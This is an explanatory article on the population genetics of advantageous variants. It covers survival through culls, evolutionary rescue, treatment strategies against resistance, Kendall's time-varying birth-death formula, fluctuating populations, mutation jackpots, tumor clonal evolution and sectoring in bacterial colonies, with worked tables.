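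If a variant has n copies, the chance that at least one survives the cull is 1 − 0.99^n. That is 9.6% for 10 copies, 63% for 100 and 99.3% for 500. A variant with s = 0.01 establishes at around 100 copies, so the cull has more than a one-in-three chance of wiping out a variant that has only just escaped early chance loss.

A variant that survives the cull is rare again and can still be lost by chance. One that had 500 copies has about five left on average. If s = 0.01 and the population stays at its reduced size, the line has only about a 9% chance of establishing, even though it almost certainly survived the cull. If the population regrows at r = 0.1 toward its old size, the survivors gain the advantages of an expanding population. Each remaining copy then has about a 20% chance of surviving, and the line establishes about 63% of the time.

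All of this assumes that the cull hits each copy independently. If all 500 copies run on machines that go down together, they count as a single copy, and their chance of surviving is 1%.

A short dip followed by a full recovery may barely change the establishment flux. Otto and Whitlock consider a population that drops for one generation and immediately returns to its old size. If it drops to a tenth, that generation produces a tenth as many new variants, but each has ten times the usual chance of establishing because the population is about to grow tenfold. Variants from the previous generation lose nine-tenths of their copies on average, but each remaining copy also has ten times the usual chance, so the two effects cancel in both generations.

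The cancellation is only approximate, and it fails when the dip is deep. For a tenfold dip with s = 0.01, Haldane's equation gives a flux about 8% below normal. For a hundredfold dip, a copy present at the bottom would need a survival chance of nearly 200% to make up for the loss. Its actual chance is 86%, and the flux in that generation and the one before it falls by more than half.

Recovery also has to be fast. If the population regrows from 1% of its capacity at r = 0.1 per generation, each copy present at the bottom has a 20% chance of survival under the logistic formula, ten times the usual 2%. But the population is a hundred times smaller, so the flux at the bottom is only a tenth of normal.

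### Evolutionary rescue

A population shrinking toward zero can survive if a variant appears that can grow under the new conditions. Biologists call this *evolutionary rescue*. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith described it as a race, because the variant has to establish before the population dies out.

Orr and Unckless (2008), in *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, calculated a variant's chance of survival after a sudden change that leaves the common version unable to replace itself. Let D be the rate of decline, so that r = −D and each individual of the common version leaves 1 − D offspring on average. (Orr and Unckless write r for D.) A carrier of the variant leaves (1 + s)(1 − D), or about 1 + s − D. If s is larger than D, one new copy has a survival chance of about 2(s − D).

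The population has N individuals when the decline begins and N(1 − D)^t after t generations, so it produces NU new variants in the first generation, NU(1 − D) in the second, NU(1 − D)² in the third, and so on. This series adds up to NU/D, so the population can produce only a limited number of new variants, however long the decline lasts.

The population dies out if every one of those variants fails, which happens with probability (1 − 2(s − D))^(NU/D). For small s − D this is close to an exponential, and the chance of rescue by a new variant is

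P(rescue) ≈ 1 − exp(−2NU(s − D)/D)

Faster decline reduces the chance because fewer variants appear (the D in the denominator) and each one is more likely to be lost (the s − D term).

The table shows the result for a population of 10,000 with U = 0.0001 and s = 0.07.

| Decline per generation (D) | New variants before extinction | Survival chance of each | Chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 10% | 99% |
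| 0.04 | 25 | 6% | 78% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 4% | 55% |
| 0.06 | 17 | 2% | 28% |
| 0.07 or more | 14 or fewer | 0 | 0 |

The chance falls from near certainty to zero as D rises from 2% to 7%. At D = 7%, about 14 variants still appear, and each outperforms the common version, but none can grow.

Orr and Unckless checked the formula against simulations with randomly varying offspring numbers, and it matched them well for moderate values of s. They also simulated populations in which crowding limits the variant's growth while the population is large. Rescue was then less likely than the formula predicts, because most new variants appear early in the decline, when the population is still crowded.

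If rescue happens, the variant responsible probably arose early. The chance that it arose in generation t is about D × exp(−Dt), which falls at the same rate as the population. Half of all rescuing variants therefore appear before the population has halved, which takes about 14 generations when D = 0.05.

The rescue takes much longer to become visible. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, calculated that the average size of a rescued population falls and then rises in a U shape. For rescue by a new variant, the low point comes after about ln(2Ns)/s generations. In the example with D = 0.05, that is just over 100 generations, and by then the average rescued population has shrunk to about 200 individuals, 2% of its original size. About 140 of them carry the variant. For most of that time, the population would appear to be going extinct to an observer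 who counted only individuals.

### Variants that were already there

A population may already contain carriers when the decline begins. These can be left over from a time when the variant was harmless, or even slightly harmful, and become advantageous only when conditions change. If a fraction p of the population carries the variant at the start, there are Np copies, and the chance that at least one establishes is

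P(rescue) ≈ 1 − exp(−2Np(s − D))

Unlike the formula for new variants, this one has no D in the denominator. The copies exist before the decline starts, so a faster decline can't stop them from appearing, though it can still lower each copy's chance of survival.

According to the two formulas, existing copies are more likely than new variants to rescue the population if p is larger than U/D, whatever the values of N and s. With U = 0.0001 and D = 0.05, the threshold is 0.2%, so 20 existing copies in a population of 10,000 are as likely to rescue it as all the new variants it would produce on its way to extinction.

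How common the variant was beforehand depends on whether it used to carry a cost. If it did, selection kept removing copies while new ones kept appearing, and the two processes balance when p equals U divided by the cost. Existing copies then matter more than new ones if the old cost was smaller than D. Variants that had no effect before the change could drift to much higher numbers. Orr and Unckless calculated the chance of rescue for both cases in a population of 10,000, with s = 0.03 and one new variant per million individuals per generation:

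| Source of the rescuing variant | D = 0.01 | D = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| New variants only | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Existing copies, previously harmful (1% cost) | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Existing copies, previously neutral | 10.5% | 9.3% |

Doubling the rate of decline cuts the chance of rescue by new variants to a quarter, but it reduces the chance of rescue by previously neutral ones by only about a tenth. In these calculations, a neutral variant is usually either absent or present in many copies. With many copies, halving each one's chance of survival makes little difference, because at least one will probably establish anyway.

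Orr and Unckless conclude that rescue by new or previously harmful variants is often unlikely when it depends on one or a few genes. A population that can be rescued in many ways has better odds, because U then covers all of them. Their models leave out rescue by many small changes, each too weak to stop the decline alone. They also treat a variant's effects before and after the change as unrelated, as do most models, according to the 2014 review *Evolutionary rescue*. It reports that researchers in conservation and in medicine had separately concluded that existing variants contribute more than new ones over a wide range of conditions, but that there had been little empirical testing of this conclusion.

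### Experiments on rescue

Yeast has been the main laboratory organism for testing these ideas. Andrew Gonzalez and Graham Bell exposed hundreds of yeast populations of different sizes to salt concentrations that would normally kill them. Some recovered within 25 generations. Small populations almost always died out. Populations above a clear threshold size were large enough to contain resistant cells and to avoid dying out by chance before those cells multiplied.

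*Evolutionary rescue and adaptation to abrupt environmental change* (Gonzalez and Bell, 2013) describes a later experiment on whether earlier exposure to mild stress makes rescue more likely. The researchers kept hundreds of populations of two yeast species at various non-lethal salt concentrations for about 100 generations, then moved them all to 150 grams of salt per liter, which was lethal to their ancestors. They expected populations from saltier conditions to do better, because variants that tolerate salt should already have spread there. This was true of baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, but in its close relative *Saccharomyces paradoxus*, populations from saltier conditions were rescued less often.

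A harsh history can increase the number of useful variants, which raises p in the formula. But stress also tends to keep populations small, which lowers N and slows the supply of new variants. The experiment shows that we can't assume earlier stress will help, but it doesn't establish that these effects explain the difference between the two species.

Conditions can also worsen gradually. *Range adaptation and eco-evolutionary rescue in a deteriorating environment* (Gonzalez and Bell, 2011) describes an experiment that exposed groups of yeast populations to salt rising at three different rates. In some groups the populations were isolated, while in others the researchers moved cells between neighboring populations or among all of them. Adaptation was more common when salt rose slowly and cells moved only between neighbors. When conditions then worsened abruptly, the frequency of rescue depended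 on both the earlier rate of change and the amount of movement. The title of a 2013 study by Lindsey, Gallie and colleagues states a similar conclusion: *Evolutionary rescue from extinction is contingent on a lower rate of environmental change*.

*Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* (Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg, 2013) separated the effect of population size from that of existing variation in bacteria exposed to an otherwise lethal antibiotic. Large populations were more likely to recover than small ones, as in yeast. Because large populations normally contain more variants too, the researchers also increased diversity in some populations without changing their size, and those populations recovered more often. The rescued populations shrank and then grew again, following the U shape that the theory predicts.

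Survivors may also need a refuge. *Nutrient-rich spatial refuges buffer against extinction and promote evolutionary rescue* describes a more recent salt experiment with bacteria, in which six populations lasted all 20 days at high salt. All six had plentiful nutrients and grew in undisturbed cultures, where local differences in conditions could persist. A refuge slows the decline of the common version and gives rescuing variants more time to appear, which has the same effect in the formula as a smaller D.

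There is much less evidence from wild populations. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* explains that estimating a probability of extinction requires following many replicate populations for many generations, and that when a wild population recovers, it is hard to rule out improved conditions as the explanation. The clearest cases involve pesticides, antibiotics and pollution, where the cause of the stress is known and populations have plainly survived it.

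### Fast or moderate removal

Doctors who treat infections and farmers who control pests want to prevent rescue. The formula for new variants suggests that they should remove the population quickly. This leaves fewer individuals to produce resistant variants, and if D exceeds s, no new variant can establish.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that s stays the same as D increases. A variant that makes its carriers immune to a pesticide has a larger advantage over the common version when the pesticide kills faster. Its survival depends on the carriers' own growth rate, s − D, which the pesticide doesn't reduce. Otto and Whitlock point out that this rate may even go up, because the carriers no longer have to compete with the insects that the pesticide kills, an effect known as *competitive release*. They add that insects with only partial resistance will probably still decline. A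 harsh treatment therefore tends to eliminate weak variants and favor those with large effects.

A simple model shows how the supply of new variants trades off against competitive release. Suppose a population starts at its carrying capacity of 10,000 and the common version then declines at rate D. Carriers of a resistant variant are immune to removal. They would grow by 10% per generation in an empty environment but can't grow at all in a full one, and in between their growth rate is 0.1 × (1 − N/K). Let U be 0.00001. The continuous-time version of Haldane's equation gives these approximate chances of establishment:

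| Decline rate (D) | One existing copy | At least one of ten existing copies | At least one new variant | Ten existing copies or a new variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6% | 38% | 69% | 81% |
| 0.05 | 9.1% | 62% | 25% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 78% | 8% | 80% |

If there are no resistant copies at the start, fast removal is clearly better, because raising D from 0.01 to 0.2 cuts the chance of rescue from 69% to 8%. But each existing copy is about three times as likely to establish under the fastest removal as under the slowest, because it gets room to grow sooner. With ten existing copies, the population has a better chance of rescue at D = 0.2 than at D = 0.05. Slow removal also has a disadvantage that the table doesn't show, which is that the population takes 69 generations to halve at D = 0.01, compared with fewer than four at D = 0.2.

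The dispute over hard and moderate treatment is largely about whether resistant variants are already present and how strongly the common version suppresses them. *Evolutionary rescue* notes that the extent of existing resistance affects the best dose or combination of drugs. Combining two treatments that work differently may help because a variant immune to one is often still vulnerable to the other, and carriers that resist both are rarer at the start.

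Laboratory results support both parts of the argument. In Alexander and MacLean's streptomycin experiments, a dense population of drug-sensitive bacteria suppressed resistant cells when there was no drug but protected them at a moderate dose. Removing sensitive cells should therefore help resistant cells where competition holds them back, but killing the sensitive cells faster at the moderate dose might also have removed the resistant cells' protection. Whether the common version mainly suppresses or protects the rare one has to be measured in each case.

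Bell (2017) found that research on rescue in conservation and research on drug resistance had developed largely separately, and he suspected that research on pesticides and herbicides formed a third group with few links to either.

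## Calculating survival when growth and loss change over time

Each formula so far covers one pattern of growth or decline, such as a steady rate, a logistic curve or a single cull. A more general formula handles any pattern, provided we can specify a carrier's birth and death rates at every moment. The statistician David Kendall published the mathematics in 1948, but population geneticists kept solving special cases for decades. Uecker and Hermisson adapted Kendall's result to an advantageous variant in a population of changing size.

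### The general formula

Let b(t) and d(t) be the rates at which a carrier copies itself and disappears at time t, counting from the moment the variant appears. (Uecker and Hermisson write λ and μ.) Let R(t) be the line's accumulated net growth, which is b − d added up over all the time until t. The chance that the line survives is

P = 1 / (1 + ∫ d(t) × exp(−R(t)) dt)

where the integral runs from the variant's appearance into the indefinite future.

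The line averages exp(R(t)) copies at time t, counting extinct lines as zero. The formula therefore divides the death rate at each moment by the line's average size at that moment and integrates the result over time. Ripa and Dieckmann, in *Mutant Invasions and Adaptive Dynamics in Variable Environments*, describe the integral as a weighted total death rate, with most weight on periods when carriers are few. A given death rate counts ten times as much when the line averages one copy as when it averages ten.

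The derivation applies the earlier birth-death argument to a very short time, which gives

dP/dt = −(b − d)P + bP²

The squared term is awkward, but it disappears if we work with 1/P, the average number of new variants it takes to get one that survives:

d(1/P)/dt = (b − d)(1/P) − b

If the line's average size eventually grows without limit, solving this backward from the distant future gives 1/P = 1 + ∫ d(t) exp(−R(t)) dt. The deaths in each period add a separate amount to 1/P.

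If the rates are constant, the integral is d/(b − d), and the formula reduces to the earlier result, 1 − d/b. In a population of constant size, b − d equals s, so with d = 1 and s = 0.01, the chance of survival is 0.99%. If the population grows steadily, b − d equals s + r, and growth of 1% per generation raises the chance to 1.96%. These values are about half of 2s and 2(s + r), as is usual when copying and death happen at random moments. Uecker and Hermisson recover the Poisson results by halving the rate of random births and deaths.

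The growth of the whole population accumulates to N(t)/N(0), so we can also write the formula in terms of population size:

1/P = 1 + ∫ d(t) × exp(−st) × N(0)/N(t) dt

### How long later events matter

Suppose carriers copy themselves at rate 1.2 and disappear at rate 1, which gives a new variant a 16.7% chance of survival. Then the death rate rises to 1.6 for five units of time, and afterward returns to 1. The formula gives these chances:

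| When the variant appears | Survival chance |
|---|---|
| 30 units before the deaths increase | 16.3% |
| 20 units before | 14.2% |
| 10 units before | 7.3% |
| 5 units before | 3.7% |
| As the deaths increase | 1.6% |
| Halfway through the bad period | 4.7% |
| As the bad period ends | 16.7% |

For a variant that appears just as the deaths increase, 1/P is 63.5 instead of 6. The extra 57.5 shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for every five units of time that the variant appears earlier. An average line grows by the same factor in that time, which equals 1/(b − d).

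In a population of constant size, this time is 1/s, or 100 generations for s = 0.01 and 10 for s = 0.1. Weak variants are therefore affected by events much further in the future than strong ones. If the population size changes at rate r per generation, the time becomes 1/(s + r), so growth shortens it and decline lengthens it. For a variant with s = 0.05, the time is 20 generations at constant size, but 100 generations in a population that shrinks by 4% per generation.

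Events affect a variant's chance of survival gradually less the further ahead they are, so 1/s generations is not a strict cutoff. A doubling of the population 3/s generations ahead raises the chance by less than 3%, but a severe cull at the same distance can still reduce it greatly. A cull that leaves one individual in ten halves the chance of a variant that appeared 2.2/s generations earlier. A cull that leaves one in a hundred does the same to a variant that appeared 4.6/s generations earlier, and one that leaves one in a thousand does so at 6.9/s. If s = 0.001, a hundredfold cull halves the chance of a variant that appeared 4,600 generations before it.

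Slow changes in the advantage itself, s, can add up over the same period. Uecker and Hermisson found that if s starts at 0.01 and rises by only 0.0001 per generation, the variant is about 50% more likely to survive than if s stayed constant. This change might be too small to measure over a day or a year, but it doubles the advantage over 100 generations. They conclude that measuring the advantage over a short time isn't enough to predict a variant's fate.

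### Fewer births or more deaths

The survival chance depends on the death rate as well as on population size and s, because the death rate appears separately in the formula. Uecker and Hermisson show how much this can matter with two logistic populations, one in which crowding lowers the birth rate and one in which it raises the death rate.

Let d₀ be the death rate in an empty environment and N the population size when the variant appears. If crowding lowers the birth rate, their result rearranges to

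1/P = 1 + d₀ × [(1 − N/K)/(s + r) + (N/K)/s]

If crowding raises the death rate instead, 1/P is larger by (r/s) × (N/K). In the earlier example, with r = 1 and s = 0.1, this adds 5 to 1/P at half capacity, which is why the chance was 9% rather than 15%.

The difference is small if r is much lower than d₀, because the deaths from crowding then add little to those that happen anyway. It is largest for replicators that copy themselves quickly and rarely die while there is space. The next table assumes a copying rate of 1 and a death rate of 0.01 in an empty environment, with s = 0.1.

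| Size when the variant appears | Crowding lowers births | Crowding raises deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly empty | 99% | 99% |
| 10% of K | 98% | 50% |
| 50% of K | 95% | 17% |
| Full | 91% | 9% |

When both populations are full, the one with fewer births replaces 1% of its members per unit of time, while the one with more deaths replaces as many individuals as it contains. The variant has the same advantage per unit of time in both populations, but its advantage over an average lifetime is a hundred times larger in the one with fewer births.

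A variant's chance of survival also depends on whether it copies itself more or disappears less. Suppose the common version copies itself and disappears at rate 1. A variant that copies itself at rate 1.5 has a 33% chance of survival, while one that disappears at rate 0.5 has a 50% chance, although both grow equally fast on average. The difference is slight for small advantages. With s = 0.01, the chances are 0.99% and 1%.

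Uecker and Hermisson used the general formula to study evolutionary rescue in a crowded population. In their model, the carrying capacity of the common version shrinks exponentially, while a resistant variant keeps the original capacity. Competition leaves resistant copies almost no room to grow at first, so the rate at which successful variants appear peaks partway through the decline. That rate is highest at the start in Orr and Unckless's simpler formula, which keeps the variant's growth rate constant.

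Epidemiologists use similar equations. *The speed of vaccination rollout and the risk of pathogen adaptation* models lines of infection whose birth rates change over time. It calculates the chance that a new variant's line survives and the chance that the original strain dies out, then combines the two chances to find the probability of fixation.

### Populations that fluctuate

Many populations rise and fall repeatedly. For these, W. J. Ewens found a simple approximation in 1967:

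P ≈ 2s × H/N

N is the population size when the variant appears, and H is the *harmonic mean* of the population size over time, which is one divided by the average of 1/(population size). Small values affect the harmonic mean most, so a population that alternates between 1,000 and 10,000 has an ordinary mean of 5,500 but a harmonic mean of 1,818. With s = 0.01, a variant has a 3.6% chance of surviving if it appears when the population is small, and 0.36% if it appears when the population is large.

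The rule follows from the general formula when the cycle is much shorter than 1/s. In the version with population size, the term exp(−st) then hardly changes during a cycle, and a variant experiences many complete cycles while it is at risk, so we can replace 1/N(t) with its average, 1/H. The rule fails when the cycle is long, because the variant's fate then depends mainly on the part of the cycle in which it appears.

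Otto and Whitlock tested the rule on a population whose size cycles smoothly between 1,000 and 3,000, with s = 0.01. The rule was very accurate for a cycle of 10 generations. For a cycle of 100 generations, it underestimated the chance of fixation for variants that appeared while the population was growing and overestimated it for those that appeared while the population was shrinking. They also simulated a population that cycled between 10 and 190, starting at 100 in the middle of its growth phase. Kimura's formula, using the harmonic mean of the population size, predicted a fixation probability of 1.49%. The simulations gave 1.53% for a cycle of 10 generations and 1.86% for a cycle of 100.

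Real cycles can be short enough for the rule to work. Snowshoe hare numbers in the Yukon cycle every 8 to 11 years. Using 17 years of density measurements from one trapping area, Otto and Whitlock found that the rule closely matched the full calculation for a variant with s = 0.01. The harmonic mean density was about a quarter of the arithmetic mean, so the hares would accumulate advantageous variants about a quarter as fast as a constant population with the same arithmetic mean density.

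Under the harmonic-mean rule, N × P is 2sH at every point in the cycle. The population produces more variants when it is large, but each has a proportionally smaller chance of establishing, so the establishment flux stays constant. If the size changed extremely slowly, it would be almost constant for each variant, which would have the usual 2s chance. The average flux would then depend on the ordinary mean of the population size. For a population that spends equal time at 1,000 and 10,000, slow changes would produce about three times as many establishments as fast ones.

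Ripa and Dieckmann extended the rule to populations that fluctuate at random and to death rates that vary:

P ≈ s / (N × average of d/N)

Outside the average, N is the population size when the variant appears. Inside it, d and N take their values at each later moment, so deaths reduce the variant's chance most when the population is small. If the population spends equal time at 1,000 and 10,000, with a death rate of 1.5 at the smaller size and 0.5 at the larger, a new variant's chance is 29% lower than with a constant death rate of 1. If the two death rates are swapped, it is 69% higher.

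They tested their approximation on a simulated population that fluctuated around one million, with 100,000 attempted invasions from each starting state. The average error was below 5% for average advantages between 0.00005 and 0.007. For stronger variants, the outcome depended too much on what happened shortly after they appeared. Long runs of good or bad conditions reduced accuracy more than large fluctuations did, except when the population came close to extinction. Meyer and Shnerb (2019) allow the variant's advantage to differ between growth, decline and equilibrium.

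### Shared shocks

The general formula assumes that b(t) and d(t) are known in advance, so carriers live or die independently of one another. If the future is uncertain, their fates are linked because they all face the same good or bad conditions.

Suppose carriers copy themselves at rate 1.2, and their death rate will be either 0.9 or 1.3 forever, with equal probability. A single copy's line has a 25% chance of surviving if the death rate is 0.9 and no chance if it is 1.3, for an average of 12.5%. If ten copies had independent fates, at least one line would survive 74% of the time. Because they all face the same death rate, the figure is 47%, and no number of copies can raise it above 50%.

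Calculating survival under uncertainty requires finding P for each possible future and then averaging the results. Averaging the rates first can give a badly wrong answer. In this example, using the average death rate of 1.1 would give a single copy an 8.3% chance of survival instead of the correct 12.5%.

The error can also go the other way when good and bad periods alternate. Suppose every carrier leaves 1.6 offspring on average in a good generation and 0.6 in a bad one, and half of all generations are good, so the overall average is 1.1. If carriers had good and bad generations independently of one another, a line would have about a 15% chance of surviving. But if all carriers have them together, one of each multiplies the line by 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96, so it shrinks in the long run and is certain to die out. Ripa and Dieckmann credit Smith and Wilkinson (1969) with the general result that,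 when conditions vary independently from one generation to the next, a line is certain to go extinct if the average logarithm of its growth factor is negative.

### Random changes in population size

Population size also varies because births and deaths happen at random. This variation seems to matter little for a clearly advantageous variant. Uecker and Hermisson simulated a population of constant size, one that crowding kept near that size, and one with equal birth and death rates but no regulation of its size. The variant's fixation probability did not differ significantly among the three. This agrees with work by Parsons and Quince (2007) on populations that start near their equilibrium size.

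For variants with little or no advantage, random changes in population size can matter more. Parsons, Quince and Plotkin (2010), in *Some Consequences of Demographic Stochasticity in Population Genetics*, compared types with the same ratio of births to deaths but different rates of both. If the population size were fixed, each type would leave the same average number of offspring over a lifetime, and neither would have an advantage. But when the population size can vary around its carrying capacity, the type with lower rates is more likely to take over. If one type has twice the birth and death rates of the other, a single copy of the slower type is one-third more likely to reach fixation than a neutral variant, and a single copy of the faster type is one-third less likely.

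The faster type grows more quickly when the population is small. In one simulation that started with ten individuals of each type, it took the lead during the expansion, but the slower type dominated after the population leveled off. Parsons and colleagues show that no single effective population size, including the harmonic mean, reproduces this behavior. However, the effect is tiny compared with an ordinary advantage in a large population. Among a million individuals, it raises the fixation probability of one copy of the slower type from 1 in a million to about 1.3 in a million, whereas a variant with s = 0.01 has a 1% or 2% chance of fixation.

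Random population sizes also tend to be correlated from one generation to the next. Jain and Sumuni (2025), in *Dynamics of fixation probability in a population with fluctuating size*, studied a neutral variant in a population whose average size initially grows linearly. A model that ignored this correlation considerably overestimated the chance that the variant would fix by intermediate times, but gave the same chance of eventual fixation.

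A variant's success may also depend on how its advantage works. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* (Czuppon and Traulsen, 2018) models two types that have the same birth rate and the same death rate in the absence of competition, and differ only in how competition affects them. The variant's success depended mainly on its death rate from competition with the common version. The difference between the types had a larger effect in populations that started large, where competition causes more of the deaths.

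### Neutral and harmful variants

Like Haldane's equation, Kendall's formula gives neutral and harmful variants no chance of surviving in a population of constant size. It also gives zero for some variants whose advantage fades over time, even if they could fix before losing it.

Uecker and Hermisson found that their formula is usually excellent when it gives a chance of at least 10/N. In a constant population of 1,000, this threshold is 1%. When the formula gives 0.1% in that population, the exact fixation probability is 0.16%.

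In the same issue of *Genetics*, D. Waxman published a numerical method for calculating the fixation probability of any variant, including neutral and harmful ones. It builds on Kimura's diffusion approach and allows both the population size and s to change over time. Uecker and Hermisson describe the two papers as complementary. Their own formulas show which rates matter and when, but apply only to variants that are clearly advantageous on average.

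Waxman's approach is most useful when few individuals remain. In a population of 200, the threshold of 10/N is 5%, so with Poisson offspring numbers the branching formula becomes unreliable for advantages below about 2.5%.

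## How many variants establish during an expansion, and how common they become

A variant that appears early in an expansion has a good chance of survival, but a small population produces few variants. The establishment flux, N × U × P, accounts for both. During logistic growth, the flux rises until the population reaches capacity, because the population grows faster than a new variant's chance of survival falls.

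Suppose a single founder starts a population with room for 10,000 individuals, each of which inherits from one parent. Let r = 0.1 and s = 0.01. The logistic formula gives these values:

| Population size | Generation | Survival chance of a new variant | Establishing variants per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 22% | 0.22U |
| 10 | 23 | 22% | 2.2U |
| 100 | 46 | 20% | 20U |
| 1,000 | 70 | 11% | 110U |
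| 5,000 | 92 | 3.7% | 183U |
| 10,000 | 140 or later | 2% | 200U |

From the first row to the last, a variant's chance of establishing falls elevenfold and the flux rises about 900-fold. The flux reaches half its final value at just 833 individuals, about 8% of capacity. Otto and Whitlock explain that the flux levels off sooner than the population does because a variant's chance depends on future growth. The flux levels off even sooner for weaker variants. With s = 0.001, it is already at 92% of its final value when the population is at 10% of capacity.

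Adding up the flux over time gives the number of establishing variants that each stage of growth produces.

| Stage | Generations | Variants that arise | Variants that establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 100 individuals | 46 | 1,000U | 210U |
| From 100 to 1,000 | 24 | 9,500U | 1,390U |
| From 1,000 to 5,000 | 22 | 59,000U | 3,370U |
| At capacity | 25 | 250,000U | 5,000U |

The population takes 92 generations to grow to half capacity. About 5,000U of the variants that arise in that time establish, about as many as in 25 generations at capacity. If each variant had only the usual 2% chance of establishing, about 1,400U would. Growth therefore more than triples the number that establish, but only about 4% of them arise in the first 46 generations, when each variant's chance is highest.

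Whether those first generations matter depends on U. If U is 0.0001, there is a 39% chance that at least one establishing variant arises while the population grows to half capacity, and a 2% chance that one arises before the population reaches 100 individuals. For the second chance to be 50%, about one new copy in 300 would have to carry a new advantageous variant.

These figures are based on smooth growth from a single founder. Most lines started by a single founder die out, and those that survive reach half capacity about 17 generations sooner than in the table because they happened to grow quickly early on. This barely changes the totals, because few variants arise while the population is tiny.

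### What an early variant gains

Early variants that survive start with a larger share of the population. Uecker and Hermisson found that a surviving line grows as if it had started from 1/P copies, which implies an effective starting share of 1/(NP).

| Population size when the variant arises | Effective starting copies | Starting share | Generations to reach half the population |
|---|---|---|---|
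| 100 | 5 | 5% | 294 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 469 |
| 5,000 | 27 | 0.55% | 521 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 529 |

A variant that arises at 100 individuals has a head start of about 235 generations over one that arises at capacity, counting each from its own first appearance. It also appears some 90 generations before the population is 99% full, so at any given date its lead over a latecomer is longer still. (The formula breaks down for the first few individuals, where it would give a share above 100%.)

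The flux is U × NP and the starting share is 1/(NP), so their product is always U. Each generation of the expansion therefore contributes the same expected share of the population in new variants. Early generations rarely contribute a variant, but when they do, it starts with a larger share than each of the many variants that late generations contribute.

A 5% starting share is an average, and individual lines vary widely around it by chance. In a birth-death process with constant rates, the long-run size of a surviving line, relative to its expected growth, follows an exponential distribution (Gunnarsson, Leder and Zhang, 2023, *Limit theorems for the site frequency spectrum of neutral mutations*). About one surviving line in ten therefore reaches less than a tenth of the average size, and one in ten reaches more than 2.3 times it. Of the variants that arise at 100 individuals and survive,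 a tenth end up with a share of about 0.5% or less, which is no more than the average for variants that arise late.

Growth of the whole population does not speed up the change in shares, so a variant with s = 0.01 rises only from 5% to 7.7% while this population grows from 100 to 5,000. A line that started at the same share with no advantage would still have 5%, and one with a 1% disadvantage would have 3.2%. So just after an expansion, a variant may be common mainly because it arose early.

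### Jackpots

Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück used this effect in 1943 to test whether bacteria become resistant to a virus through contact with it or whether some are already resistant. They grew many separate cultures of *E. coli* from small numbers of cells, spread each on a plate covered with the virus, and counted the colonies that grew. If contact with the virus caused resistance, every cell would have the same small chance of becoming resistant, and the counts would differ only moderately between cultures. Instead, many cultures had few or no resistant colonies, while occasional ones had a hundred or more. In these "jackpot" cultures, a resistance mutation had happened to occur early.

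In a culture that doubles every generation, going back one generation halves the number of cells that could mutate but doubles the number of descendants each mutation leaves. Each generation's mutations therefore contribute the same number of mutant cells on average, as in the logistic example. This average is a poor estimate for a single culture, because most cultures never have an early mutation.

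Gunnarsson and colleagues found that a few mutations become far more common than the rest. If no cells die and mutations don't affect growth, the proportion of mutations present in at least j cells is 1/j. Half of the mutations are in a single cell, one in 100 is in at least 100 cells, and one in 1,000 is in at least 1,000. Durrett had found a similar law for populations with deaths. If we count only cells whose lines of descent survive, the expected number of mutations present in at least a fraction f of those cells is proportional to 1/f.

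### Tumors

Colorectal cancer may work in a similar way. *Advances in Colorectal Cancer Cell Biology and Clonal Evolution* summarizes the classic account, in which a benign growth becomes malignant as mutations and chromosome damage accumulate one after another. If each new change gave the cells carrying it a large advantage, we would expect successive clones (groups of cells with a common ancestor) to take over the tumor.

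Sottoriva and colleagues proposed a different "Big Bang" model in 2015. They analyzed the DNA of 349 individual glands from 15 colorectal tumors. Each gland is a small tube that grows from a few stem cells, so its DNA gives a local sample of the tumor's ancestry. They used computer models to infer what kind of growth could have produced the differences between glands. *Catch my drift?*, a review by members of the same team, reports that the data fitted a single expansion in which many early clones coexisted for a long time. A stepwise accumulation of cancer-driving mutations could not explain the data. Selection seemed too weak for any clone to take over much of the tumor quickly, and mutations that arose in an established tumor were unlikely to become common enough to detect.

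A short expansion would give a fitter clone little time to displace the early clones. If no cells die, a tumor grows from 1,000 cells to a billion in 20 doublings. A clone that starts as one of those 1,000 cells, with an advantage of 10% per generation, increases its share only about sevenfold in that time, from 0.1% to 0.7%. But many tumor cells die, so a real tumor needs more generations to reach the same size, and selection has longer to act.

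Uchi and coworkers sampled several regions within each of nine colorectal cancers. According to the review *Colorectal Cancer*, mutations in driver genes such as APC and KRAS came first and were shared by the whole tumor, and neutral evolution produced the later branches. In one tumor, though, one of the two main branches had extra copies of MYC, a gene that promotes growth in many cancers, and these could well have given that branch an advantage.

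*Subclonal diversity arises early even in small colorectal tumours* supports the idea that the clones arise early, but not that they are equal. It reports that even small benign growths can have several disease-causing mutations, and links early diversity to differences in how the growths later develop. *Tumor Heterogeneity in Primary Colorectal Cancer and Corresponding Metastases* finds good evidence for several models of tumor evolution and suggests they probably complement one another.

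The disagreement is hard to settle with tumors that researchers can sample only after they have grown, because weak selection and no selection leave similar patterns over a short history. The Big Bang model concerns which of the founding cell's descendants became common. Advantages can still be important in cancer under this model, because the founding cell already had mutations that made it multiply abnormally.

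### Bacterial colonies

Laboratory colonies allow a cleaner test because researchers can choose founders that have no advantage over one another. Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues (2008), in *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation*, mixed two strains of *E. coli* that were identical except for a fluorescent protein. They placed a drop of about a million cells on a plate of nutrient jelly and photographed the growing colony for four days.

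The strains were mixed in equal numbers, but as the colony grew, it separated into wedge-shaped sectors of a single color. Cells from the sectors grew no faster than their ancestors, so a growth advantage could not explain the pattern. In a shaken flask, a million cells would have stayed close to their starting proportions.

On a plate, only cells near the edge of the colony have room and food to contribute to the expansion. Hallatschek and colleagues estimated that this band was about 70 micrometers wide, based on the speed of the edge and a doubling time of 90 minutes. (*Mechanisms driving spatial distribution of residents in colony biofilms*, a later review, gives 30 micrometers for *E. coli*.) Although the colony is large, the group of cells that founds each new ring is small, so chance strongly affects its makeup.

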